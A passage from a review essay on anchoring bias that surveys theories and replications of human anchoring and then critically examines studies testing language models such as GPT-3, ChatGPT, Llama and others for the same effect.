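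The reversal in the city study may have occurred because respondents chose the middle of the range that the hint left open. The hints placed the true distance above the low anchor or below the high one. For a distance of 647 km, the anchors would be 388 and 906 km, on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300. Someone who reads "more than 388" and clicks the middle of the remaining range will answer 844, and someone who reads "less than 906" and does the same will answer 453. Low anchors then produce higher answers without any failure of reasoning.

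Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the theory. They still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation, but suggest dropping the assumption that people move in only one direction. Someone might move too far from the anchor and then come partway back.

The four studies give strong evidence against step-by-step adjustment from provided anchors, but none of them used self-generated anchors. In some earlier studies, participants did report steps in one direction when asked to record each step. However, one of those studies was about price negotiations, where people normally make a series of offers, and another told participants to move in only one direction. It still seems sensible to think that people answer questions like the one about vodka by working from a value they know to be wrong, even though the claims about warnings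 and mental load have failed.

### Explanations based on memory and scales

Adjustment also does not fully explain the effect of anchors that already seem plausible. A person who stops at the first plausible value should repeat such an anchor, yet people's answers usually shift only part of the way toward it.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that anchoring can occur without adjustment, through a process called selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles, a person considers whether it could be about that long and looks for facts that fit, such as the number of states it passes through. These facts are still easy to recall when the absolute question follows, so the estimate is high. An anchor of 70 miles brings different facts to mind.

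On this account, the number affects the answer by bringing to mind ideas about a particular object. The effect should be strongest when the comparative and absolute questions draw on the same knowledge, and it could persist through any number of unrelated questions. Strack and Mussweiler found that the strength of anchoring depended on whether the information from the comparative question applied to the absolute one. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that the comparative question should add nothing if the absolute question would bring the same information to mind by itself. Their studies found no anchoring effect in such a case.

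Other tests have gone against the theory. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019), Harris, Blower and colleagues could not reproduce one of the theory's main supporting results. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), Bahník tested the middle step directly by asking people, after the comparison, to name an example from the object's category. If the anchor had brought fitting information to mind, the examples should have matched it, but they did not. Röseler and colleagues call the theory falsified, which may be too strong given the 2016 result, but the step that distinguishes the theory from its rivals has little support.

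Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's 2012 explanation, scale distortion, holds that the anchor changes how large other numbers seem but not how the person thinks of the object. After someone has thought about a raccoon's weight, 1,000 pounds seems enormous, so they give a lower estimate of a giraffe's weight even though they picture the same giraffe. Under this explanation, the anchor must be on the same scale as the answer but can belong to a different object. In one of their experiments, an anchor influenced estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people had compared the anchor with the price of the camera or of a GPS device.

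The distortion should also be brief, since the next number on the scale would replace it. Bahník tested this with 512 people in Prague in *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021). For each of 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower, participants generated a number from 1 to 1,000 on a display like a slot machine and said whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so 12 questions about other objects separated each anchor from its estimate.

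The anchors still had a clear effect. Estimates rose by about 234 metres between the lowest possible anchor and the highest, an anchoring index of 0.23. The anchor for the previous object had no detectable influence. Scale distortion cannot easily explain these results, though Bahník notes that people might have formed an estimate during the comparison and remembered it later.

The same experiment helps with a question that the price experiments left open. Its anchors were random, participants watched the display produce them, and the questions had factual answers. The index is smaller than the 0.36 for the wheel but much larger than the roughly 0.06 for the wine in Amsterdam. So a plainly random number can influence factual estimates, at least when people have compared the number with the object.

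*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that an anchor makes answers far from it feel extreme, and that people who are unsure avoid extreme answers. This could happen alongside any of the other processes.

The simplest proposal is numeric priming, in which a recently seen number stays active in memory and comes to mind when a person needs an answer. The person doesn't have to compare the number with the quantity being estimated, and the two don't have to share a unit. The main evidence is the handwriting study by Wilson and colleagues. The effect in that study was short-lived, which fits the view in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (2016) that priming by bare numbers is likely to fade sooner than effects based on meaning.

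Priming is a poor general explanation of anchoring. If anchoring worked by bringing recent numbers to mind, the number just before an estimate should have mattered most in Prague, but it hardly mattered. Röseler and colleagues also mention an experiment in which numbers shown too briefly for people to notice influenced price estimates under time pressure. A later study failed to reproduce that effect.

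### Stopping early to save effort

Lieder and colleagues accept that people adjust too little, but question whether this is irrational. Thinking takes time, and each further adjustment usually improves an estimate less than the one before. A person who wants a good answer in a reasonable time should therefore stop adjusting before the error is gone.

In an invented example, an estimate starts 80 km too low and each step halves the remaining error. The person loses one point for each kilometre of error in the final answer and eight points for each step taken. The first three steps are worthwhile because they save 40, 20 and 10 points. The fourth would save only five, so the person should stop 10 km short. If the penalty for error were three times as large, the fourth step would be worthwhile and the person should stop 5 km short. In both cases the answer still leans towards the anchor, because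 another step would lose more points than it saved.

This account predicts less anchoring when accuracy matters more, and more anchoring when people are penalized for taking longer or are under mental load. Lieder and colleagues report that their mathematical model explains ten findings about anchoring, including the effects of payment for accuracy. But they also describe findings about mental load and need for cognition as critical for their account, and Röseler, Bögler and colleagues could not reproduce these and some other results. Lieder's team later found that people relied more on anchors when they were penalized for taking longer, but the task was so unusual that Röseler and colleagues doubt whether it measured anchoring in the ordinary sense.

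A sensible stopping rule also doesn't explain why anyone would start from a random number. Lieder and colleagues use Grice's point about relevance to argue that the number in an everyday question is usually a clue, so it is reasonable to start there. This explanation works less well when participants have just watched a machine generate the number, unless they are following a habit that is usually useful but doesn't help here.

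### How uncertainty changes the size of the effect

Even if everyone reached their answers by the same process, the size of a shift would depend on how much they knew. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) separates the observed anchoring effect from the underlying bias and from noise, the imprecision of people's judgements. Larger quantities are harder to judge precisely, so the range of answers that seem plausible grows with the quantity. In 11 experiments with 3,552 adults, who judged quantities such as hotel prices and the number of dots in a picture, anchoring effects were greater for larger quantities. Comparisons between relevant and irrelevant anchors showed that imprecision amplified an existing bias rather than creating the effect.

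Suppose two people look at a picture of 200 dots. One is confident that there are between 180 and 220, and the other thinks there could be anywhere from 140 to 260. Both adjust from the anchor and stop at the near edge of their range. With anchors of 100 and 300, the first person answers 180 from the low anchor and 220 from the high one, which gives an anchoring index of 0.2. The second answers 140 and 260, which gives an index of 0.6. The second person appears three times as biased even though both follow the same rule.

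An anchoring index therefore reflects uncertainty as well as bias. A fair comparison between people, questions or language models also requires a measure of uncertainty, such as the spread of answers given without an anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman's method partly corrects for uncertainty by placing the anchors further apart when the calibration group's answers vary more. Researchers lose that correction if they reuse anchors chosen for students in 1995 on a model that answers questions about rivers and mountains far more accurately.

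Results may also not carry over from one kind of task to another. The students at the blackboard had a partial answer, people who start from the freezing point of water know which way to adjust, and the participants in Prague had a random number that they had compared with a building. Psychologists call all three cases anchoring because the answers stay too close to a starting value, but people may reach those answers in different ways. A language model could therefore show the effect in one task and not in the others.

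## Replications and pooled results on human anchoring

A single experiment with a hundred students can succeed or fail by luck, and journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. Psychologists have therefore repeated anchoring experiments at many sites at once. They have also used meta-analyses to average the effects across published studies and look for reasons why the effects differ. This work supports a strong claim that numbers sway people who have to consider them before answering, but only a weak claim that numbers sway people when they are merely present.

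### Standard anchors in 36 samples

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States. Psychologists call the project Many Labs 1. Its anchoring test used four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995): the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. On every question and in every sample, people who saw the high anchor gave significantly higher estimates than people who saw the low one.

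The usual measure of such a difference is Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Researchers conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. In Many Labs 1, d ranged from 1.17 for the distance to New York to 2.42 for the number of births. The original study's d is 0.93, but anchoring probably wasn't much stronger in the replication. Klein and colleagues took the original figure from an average correlation across 15 questions, so it isn't directly comparable. The LessWrong forum post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* compares the raw estimates and finds that the gap between the high and low groups was smaller in the replication on all four questions. A smaller gap can produce a larger d if people's answers are less spread out. For example, a gap of 1,200 miles with a standard deviation of 1,300 gives a d of 0.92, while a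 gap of 600 miles with a standard deviation of 300 gives a d of 2.

In the replication, the researchers also replaced the comparative question with its answer, for example telling people that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet. This made the anchor part of a true statement about the mountain, so one could object that people were right to use it.

Taken literally, though, the hint should move estimates away from the anchor, because it rules out only low answers. Hints of this form did so in the time-pressure study of distances between cities, but in Many Labs 1, answers moved towards the anchor. People seem to have responded to more than the literal content, either because of a bias or because they assumed nobody would normally mention 2,000 feet unless Everest were fairly low. The experiment clearly shows that the shift is real, but it can't separate these two explanations.

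The size of the effect differed between samples, most of all for the question about Chicago's population. Testing people in the United States or elsewhere, or in a laboratory or online, made little difference. Klein and colleagues suggest that people in some samples knew more about the answers.

### Numbers that are merely present

An incidental anchor is a number that people happen to see but aren't asked to consider. In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that such numbers sway judgements too. In one of their studies, people who saw a picture of a football player wearing number 94 thought him more likely to tackle the opposing quarterback than people who saw him wearing 54. In another, 207 people predicted how much of a new phone's sales would come from the United States rather than Europe. The average answer was 58.1% when the phone was called P97 and 51.9% when it was called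 P17, an effect size of d = 0.30.

*Many Labs 2* (2018), a second project led by Klein, repeated the phone study with 6,826 people. The average estimates were 49.87% of sales for the P97 and 48.98% for the P17, a difference of d = 0.04 (margin of error −0.01 to 0.09). Even the top of that margin would be only about two percentage points of sales. The numbers in the two names are 80 apart, so the anchoring index, calculated from averages, is about 0.01, compared with 0.08 in the original phone study and about 0.49 for standard questions.

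Critcher and Gilovich had used paper questionnaires in case the number keys on a keyboard acted as anchors. Eleven of the replication sites therefore gave the task on paper, to a total of 1,112 people. The average for the P97 at those sites was a quarter of a point lower than for the P17.

A replication can also fail because participants don't pay attention to any part of the task. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, 2020) makes this explanation unlikely. In its three studies of price estimates, the standard anchoring procedure produced robust effects, while incidental numbers produced no statistically significant effect. Shanks and his co-authors conclude that anchoring occurs only when people have to think explicitly about the anchor. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* (2021) reports five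 experiments with results consistent with this conclusion. Estimates shifted when people saw a number together with phrases meant to bring related ideas to mind, but not when they saw either one alone.

Selective publication can explain why earlier studies of incidental anchors succeeded. A small study has a large margin of error, so it reaches statistical significance only if its effect happens to be large. If journals print only significant results, the small studies they publish will report bigger effects than the large ones. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a blog post, finds this pattern in the published studies. It estimates that a study with no sampling error would show a correlation of about 0.04, which is not reliably different from zero. About 73% of the published tests succeeded, but based on the strength of their evidence, only about 6% of such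 tests should succeed, or 26% at most.

An earlier meta-analysis of nearly the same studies had found a d of 0.40, even after correcting for publication bias. The blog post's author suspected errors in its coding and used only the test behind each study's claim. Such choices evidently affect the result a great deal, which is a reason to put more weight on Many Labs 2, whose researchers committed to their test before they knew the result.

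The most convincing exception comes from 1,477 classic car sales at auction, where each car's price influenced the price of the next, with a d of about 0.2. But bidders had been following the previous sale, and its price was some evidence of how eagerly people in the room were bidding.

An anchor's relevance is separate from the attention it gets. In Bahník's Prague experiment, irrelevant slot-machine numbers swayed people who had compared them with the object in question. The failed replications tested irrelevant numbers that people could ignore, such as the one in a phone's name. Replication Index therefore goes too far in concluding that there is no support for the idea that irrelevant numbers can bias numerical judgements. The failures also make the handwriting study by Wilson and colleagues look less secure, although copying out five pages of numbers takes far more attention than reading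 a phone's name.

### The average of half a century of experiments

The largest meta-analysis, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (*Management Science*), covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect is a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a margin of error from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means the average person who saw a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of people who saw a low one.

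Schley and Weingarten describe the publication bias in this literature as extensive, but the anchoring effect remains large after they correct for it. In an earlier draft, *50 Years of Anchoring*, they said the corrections reduced the effect only a little.

The narrow margin of error applies to the average and doesn't predict the result of the next experiment. Meta-analysts measure disagreement between studies with a statistic called I², the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences rather than chance. Here it is almost 94%. If half of all anchoring experiments had a true effect of 0.2 and the other half a true effect of 1.45, the average would also be 0.825, but no experiment would have a true effect close to it.

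Some of the disagreement follows a pattern. Schley and Weingarten find that effects shrink or vanish for incidental anchors, for random numbers, and for anchors on a different dimension from the answer, such as a weight before a question about height. They find the same when people have a financial incentive, when researchers try to counteract the bias, and when the anchor comes with an indication of whether the true value is higher or lower. The draft also lists knowledge of the subject among these conditions.

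These comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways at once. Economists, for instance, usually pay participants according to their answers, and they may also choose different questions from psychologists. To find out which features matter, Schley and Weingarten varied them in an experiment with 1,968 people, also reported in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*. Anchoring was again weaker when the anchor was less informative or on a different dimension, when people felt they knew the subject, and after attempts to counteract the bias. Incentives and directional information made little or no difference, so their apparent effects in the comparisons between studies may be due to other features of those studies.

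More extreme anchors and mental load both increased the anchoring effect. The mental load result conflicts with the replications by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, but those were small enough to have missed a modest effect, so whether load increases anchoring seems open for now.

### Prices, damages and prison terms

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies from 24 articles on what people would pay for something or accept in return for it. The average correlation between the anchor and the price people named was 0.267. That corresponds to a d of roughly 0.55, well below the average for all anchoring experiments, which also include factual questions, such as those about rivers. Ariely and colleagues had found stronger correlations, and effects have tended to become smaller since.

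The kind of anchor made a clear difference.

| Kind of anchor | Studies | Average correlation | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the product | 10 | 0.415 | 0.328 to 0.495 |
| Fixed number without an explanation | 20 | 0.275 | 0.101 to 0.433 |
| Explicitly random | 23 | 0.205 | 0.136 to 0.272 |
| On a different scale or dimension from the price | 6 | 0.141 | −0.011 to 0.288 |

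The studies in the bottom row also appear in one of the rows above, because an anchor can be both random and on the wrong scale. They include experiments that put the number in a restaurant's name, "Studio 17" or "Studio 97", and one that used tax rates as anchors for the value of an environmental good.

Squaring the correlation between anchors and prices gives the share of the variation in prices associated with the anchor. It is about 17% for relevant anchors, such as what another buyer had paid, and about 4% for random ones. The share for random anchors would be zero if people used relevant anchors purely as information and ignored random ones, and it would match the share for relevant anchors if people couldn't tell the two apart. People apparently fall between these extremes, so an experiment with a relevant anchor probably measures a mixture of sensible updating and bias. The 4% doesn't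 settle the dispute over plainly random numbers, because many of these studies used social security numbers, which some participants take to be meaningful.

Real money may weaken anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. In Li and colleagues' data, the average correlation was 0.307 when nothing was at stake, 0.240 when only some participants had to act on a decision, and 0.163 when everyone faced at least one real decision. The trend was no longer clear after the analysis accounted for other differences between the studies. A 2022 paper is titled *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, but *Anchoring in Payment* reports 16 field studies with 21,997 people, in shops and other settings where customers could pay what they wanted, and anchors influenced what they actually paid. The effect depended on how far apart the two anchors were in the ranking of usual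 payments, which supports Jacowitz and Kahneman's decision to choose anchors by percentile.

Legal decisions are closer to work where a wrong number does harm. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies in which 8,549 people decided on damages, prison terms and similar quantities. The average d was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. Part of the difference probably arises because studies without a control group compare a high anchor with a low one, which adds the upward and downward shifts together. There were some signs of publication bias.

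The anchors in these studies range from clearly relevant to plainly irrelevant. They include the sum a plaintiff demands, a legal limit on damages, a figure in evidence that the court should disregard, and an award in a similar case on a television court show. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the anchor's relevance and the decision-maker's legal expertise affect how far the anchor shifts the decision.

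Researchers have studied the plaintiff's demand most, and they disagree about how to interpret its effect. Chapman and Bornstein found in 1996 that a higher demand increased the award without changing how serious people thought the injury was. This counts against the argument that jurors are right to award more because a higher demand may be a sign of a more serious injury. But jurors who don't know what injuries are worth in court could still learn something about the usual amounts from the demand.

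An absurd damages demand should carry little information. Some researchers have found that it backfires by making the plaintiff less credible, while others have found that awards still move towards it. The second result is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. Overall, the legal studies show convincingly that numbers shift realistic decisions, but much of the shift may be defensible.

### What one person's score means

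Many studies have tried to link susceptibility to anchoring with intelligence, narcissism and other traits, but their results contradict each other. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, suspected that the susceptibility scores were at fault. They gathered more than 50,000 estimates from earlier experiments and analysed the 41 studies, with 9,825 people, in which each person had answered at least two suitable questions.

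One common score for susceptibility to anchoring divides the distance between a person's estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor. If the true value is 5 and the anchor is 6, someone who answers 5.1 scores 0.9, while someone who answers 5.6 scores 0.4 and appears more susceptible. If susceptibility is a stable trait, people who score low on one question should also tend to score low on the next.

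They hardly do. The average correlation between questions was 0.126, and only 33 of the 146 figures that Röseler and colleagues calculated were above 0.3, a common minimum for reliable measurement. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test with k questions whose scores have an average correlation of r:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability runs from 0, where the test's ranking of people is pure noise, to 1, where the ranking has no error. With six questions, the typical number in these studies, and a correlation of 0.126, the reliability is about 0.46. The test would need 17 questions to reach 0.7, which psychologists often regard as acceptable.

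Most studies with higher correlations had a different problem. If a test uses only high anchors, a person who tends to guess low will end up far from the anchor on every question and seem resistant to anchoring. Her scores will be consistent, but they reflect her habit of giving small numbers. The highest correlation, 0.93, came from a study in which people priced three hotels after seeing the same anchor, so the three answers were almost bound to agree.

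Yet the average anchoring effect in these same studies was about g = 0.7. An invented example shows how both findings can be true. An anchor raises people's estimates of a river's length by about 100 km on average, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 150 km because people know different things about rivers. With 400 people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of only about 11 km, so the effect is clear. But if one person saw the high anchor and answered 900 km, we can't tell from her answer whether she was a high guesser whom the anchor barely moved or a low guesser whom it moved a long way.

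Differences in what people know cancel out in a group average, but they still affect how individuals rank on susceptibility to anchoring. They distort the ranking most when an anchor moves everyone by about the same amount. The group effect is then easy to detect, but people barely differ in susceptibility, so their scores mostly reflect knowledge and chance. Psychologists call this pattern, which occurs with many robust effects, the reliability paradox. Röseler and colleagues also say that susceptibility may change too quickly to measure or may not exist as a general trait.

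Some tests give reliable scores, but they ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's estimate as advice, and then let them revise. Because people's first answers can also act as anchors, these tests measure how much someone prefers outside advice to their own opinion. A person who sticks to their first answer may be both resistant to advice and heavily anchored on their own number.

A language model is also a single subject, so its response to one anchor may be a poor predictor of its response to another.

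## Classic anchoring questions given directly to models

The most direct way to test a language model for anchoring is to give it a question that psychologists have asked people, sometimes with a high anchor and sometimes with a low one. Researchers have done this since 2022, and their results range from a slight reversal of the effect to shifts larger than people show. The studies differ in both the models and the prompts they use. Some prompts present the number as the result of a dice roll, others as a hint, and one as a value in a line of computer code.

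### Early tests of GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, reported anchoring in GPT-3, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They reused questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 study and set the anchors at about 50% and 150% of the true value. The United Nations has 193 members, so the anchors for that question were 96 and 290.

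A year later, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, could not replicate the effect. GPT-3 could already answer many of the usual questions, so they asked it for the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols, which it couldn't have memorised. The prompt was a snippet of code in which one line set a variable to the anchor and the next asked for the string's length. Small anchors were between 10 and 29, and large ones between 71 and 90. They ran 840 queries for each of four versions and recorded GPT-3's most probable answer.

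The average estimate was 41.5 after a small anchor and 41.3 after a large one, a difference easily explained by chance. With two anchors in the code, the averages were 41.1 and 39.9. The other two versions used the lengths of other strings as anchors, and the prompt showed those strings with their correct lengths. GPT-3's estimates averaged 45.8 after one short string and 42.0 after one long string, the opposite of an anchoring effect. The small and large anchors were about 61 apart on average, which gives this version an anchoring index of −0.06, the largest reversal of the four.

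Shaki and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 does not show the anchoring effect, but their experiment supports this only for incidental anchors, which hardly affect people either. They never asked whether the string was longer or shorter than the anchor, and a variable set in another line has no bearing on a string's length. The reversal might be a contrast effect, in which a string looks long after a short one, but nobody tested this.

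Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, got the opposite result with a different task. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, avoided definite answers about money, so they couldn't reuse the price experiments. Instead, they told it to think of a random number X, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200. They then asked it to estimate whether John, a bartender in Memphis, had more or fewer than X books in his house, and to give an exact number. They ran each version 30 times in fresh conversations and gave almost the same task to 60 people.

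ChatGPT's estimates averaged 20.8 books after the low range and 106.0 after the high one, compared with 22.5 and 80.5 for people. If we take the middle of each range as the anchor, the index is about 0.63 for ChatGPT and 0.43 for people. After the high range, the difference between ChatGPT and people fell just short of statistical significance. In a brief check with five runs per range, GPT-4 averaged 22.0 and 94.33. The second figure can't be the average of five whole numbers, so perhaps some runs produced a range or no usable answer.

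The experimenters chose the range, which could make the number informative even though the prompt calls it random and the model generates it. Asking for a number between 100 and 200 before a question about John's books may suggest that he owns hundreds of them. John is invented, so the model has little information about him beyond his job and city. The study also had no calibration group to show the effect of each range separately.

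Suri and colleagues argue that since a language model has no emotions and doesn't try to save effort, patterns in language may help produce anchoring in people too. That is possible, but similar answers to one question are weak evidence for a shared cause.

Another early paper, *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), used the random number 95 with the question about African countries and argues that ChatGPT and Google's Bard ignored it. The paper tested only one anchor, so there were no answers from a second anchor to compare. It also took the question to be what share of African countries belong to the United Nations, which made the correct answer 100%. Tversky and Kahneman meant the share of UN members that are African, and on that reading Bard's later answer of 28%, which the paper counts as an error, is correct.

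### A wheel described in words

*Anchors in the Machine* stays closer to the 1974 experiment. The prompt states that a roulette wheel landed on 10 or 65, then asks the two original questions about African countries in the United Nations. Models may have seen this famous version in training, so the paper excludes it from the overall results and relies on variants about Asian, South American, English-speaking, French-speaking and EU countries.

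The study covered six small open-weight models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. It calculated each model's expected answer from the probabilities of all whole percentages from 0 to 100, so it needed no repeated runs. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the models was 7.17 percentage points, an anchoring index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 for people in 1974. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied widely, and Llama-2-7B's answers sometimes moved away from it.

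These models are far weaker than current ones, and the paper recommends extending the test to models trained to follow instructions. The wheel is also less convincing in a prompt than in a laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw it spin. A model receives only a sentence about it, followed by a question that repeats the number, and in ordinary text writers usually have a reason for mentioning a number twice.

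*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) keeps another part of the original procedure. Its prompt gives 65 as the wheel's number and tells the model to reach its answer by moving up or down from there. A model that starts from 65 is therefore following instructions, as the people in 1974 were. The larger, newer models in this study did well on the belief questions as a whole. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly.

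### Forecasts with hints

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, published in a journal in 2026, put 62 forecasting questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with 30 runs for each. The anchors were "hints" rather than random numbers, with a note in the prompt that they "may or may not be relevant".

The questions came from *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019), in which players of a mobile forecasting game called Play the Future answered them without knowing they were in an experiment. Some players saw a high figure and others a low one, presented either as a fact that might bear on the question or as a prediction by a named member of the game's team. Yasseri and Reher chose these hints because they wanted to study anchoring outside the artificial conditions of a laboratory.

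Lou and Sun report an anchoring index of 0.45 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for people. It would be natural to conclude that GPT-4 is biased, though less than people are. But these hints are informative anchors, so a good forecaster should move towards them. A standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by its reliability:

forecast = (1 − w) × own guess + w × hint, where w = u² ÷ (u² + h²)

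Here u is the typical error of the forecaster's own guess and h is the typical error of the hint. Her own guess is the same whichever hint she sees, so it cancels out when we compare the two forecasts, leaving an anchoring index equal to w. Suppose her guesses are typically off by 10 units and she believes the hints are typically off by 11. Then w is 100 ÷ (100 + 121), or about 0.45, so she would match GPT-4's score without being biased. If she trusted the hints a bit more than her own guesses, she would match the people's score.

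The prompt's wording leaves open how much weight a model should give the hint. It describes the hint only as possibly relevant, and the word "hint" implies that the information is there to help. People who watch a wheel spin, by contrast, can see that its number has nothing to do with the United Nations.

Lou and Sun asked the models to reason step by step, to think of general principles first, to reflect on their answers, and to ignore the hints. None of these was enough to remove the hints' influence. The failure of the instruction to ignore the hints is the best evidence of bias in the study, because using them is no longer reasonable after that instruction. Similarly, people in the Virginia study could not undo a number's influence after a warning. Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from many angles so that no single one dominates. This makes sense whether or not the models are biased,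 since high and low hints would also pull a reasonable forecaster in opposite directions.

### Questions written for models

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. People wrote a few examples, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated more in the same style. Human annotators then removed questions whose answers they couldn't verify or that models could probably already answer, and looked up the true values. They preferred questions about obscure details, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, over questions about well-known facts, such as its height.

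Sixty of the questions use the standard two steps. One asks how much water the world's avocado growers use in a year, and whether the amount is higher or lower than an anchor of either 3.65 or 10.85 billion cubic metres. After answering "higher" or "lower", the model receives the question again in the same conversation, without the anchor. The other 40 questions follow a sentence containing an unrelated number. For example, a question about the weight of a pelican may follow a statement that a slot machine stopped on 114. Huang and colleagues ran each question 100 times per condition for most models.

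A two-step question counts as anchored if the high and low groups differ significantly and the anchoring index exceeds 0.4. A question with an unrelated number counts as anchored if answers with and without the extra sentence differ significantly and by more than 20% on average.

| Model | Anchoring index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Questions anchored by an unrelated number |
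|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

The figures 1B to 235B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Larger models generally shifted less than smaller ones, and the two models that reason at length before answering had the lowest indices. Huang and colleagues put the human range at 0.4 to 0.6 and say that most models anchor at least as strongly as people. Only six of the 11 models they tested do, and the three most advanced all fall below the human range.

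Two features of the scoring inflate the results. Huang and colleagues ignore the sign of the anchoring index, so if a high anchor lowered a model's estimates, the shift would still count as anchoring. Their measure for unrelated numbers also picks up ordinary variation between runs. Suppose a model answers 8 or 12 with equal probability, whether or not the prompt mentions a slot machine. Half of the pairs of answers will match, a quarter will go from 8 to 12 (a 50% difference) and a quarter from 12 to 8 (33%). The average difference is about 21%, even without anchoring. The significance test would usually keep such a question out of the percentages in the table, but with only one anchor per question, it can't show whether a real shift was towards the unrelated number or away from it.

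The two kinds of question also differ in how relevant the anchor seems. No prompt in the two-step test calls the anchor random, and a figure like 10.85 billion cubic metres looks as if it came from a report. The anchors lie between half and twice the true value, so a model that has no information about avocados would usually improve its answer by moving towards them. The slot machine number is much more clearly irrelevant, and it rarely affected the advanced models. GPT-4o showed anchoring on 36.7% of the two-step questions but on only 12.8% of the questions with an unrelated number.

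A larger model may also shift less because it has learned more facts. The annotators tried to prevent this by choosing unfamiliar questions, but a capable model can estimate the answer to an unfamiliar question from related facts. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest index on the two-step questions, which it had helped write.

Huang and colleagues traced the effect to the early layers of one small model. They also tried several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to decide on their own criteria before answering reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama but made almost no difference for Qwen. Adding a helpful background fact raised Llama's share to 50.5%. The paper's example of such a fact, that the United Kingdom has about 27.8 million households, contains a number, so this remedy may have supplied another anchor.

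### Dice before a prison sentence

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the experiment in which lawyers threw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options and writes no text. Other software can act on the probabilities directly.

The prompt stated that two dice had been tossed and gave their sum, from 2 to 12, before presenting the same shoplifting case each time. Jev then rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from three to nine months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each sum and calculated an average sentence from the probabilities. Jev's average was 6.25 months after a sum of 3 and 6.55 after a sum of 9, while the lawyers had given 5.28 and 7.81 months. The anchoring index is therefore about 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for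 the lawyers. Jev's average sentence fell slightly as the sum went from 2 to 4 and mostly rose from 5 onwards.

This anchor is among the most clearly irrelevant in these studies. It has no connection with the case, unlike the lawyers' dice, which set the prosecutor's demand. Nobody asks for a comparison with it either. Because the anchor is incidental, we should expect a smaller effect than among the lawyers.

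The scale also left less room for a shift, since the lawyers could go below three months or above nine and Jev could not. Jev was also very unsure, with an average confidence that never exceeded 17.6% on a measure where 0% means equal confidence in every option. An even spread of probability gives an average of six months, so a model this uncertain will produce averages near six regardless of the dice roll. TypeSafe warns in its documentation against using such scores to reconstruct exact values, so the comparison with the lawyers is very rough.

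Even so, sampling error does not explain the shift of 0.30 months, since its margin of error runs from 0.29 to 0.32. The shift could matter where software applies a cutoff. If a court's system flagged every sentence above 6.5 months for review, it would flag the average sentence after a 9 but not after a 3. But all 5,500 responses concern one shoplifting case. In another of the study's tests, Jev answered a well-known probability problem correctly all 500 times and a reworded version wrongly all 500 times, so a result from one scenario may not hold in another.

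### Why the results disagree

The table below orders the studies by effect size. Some indices are rough calculations from published averages, and the human figures come from the nearest comparable task.

| Study | How the prompt presents the number | Index for models | Index for people |
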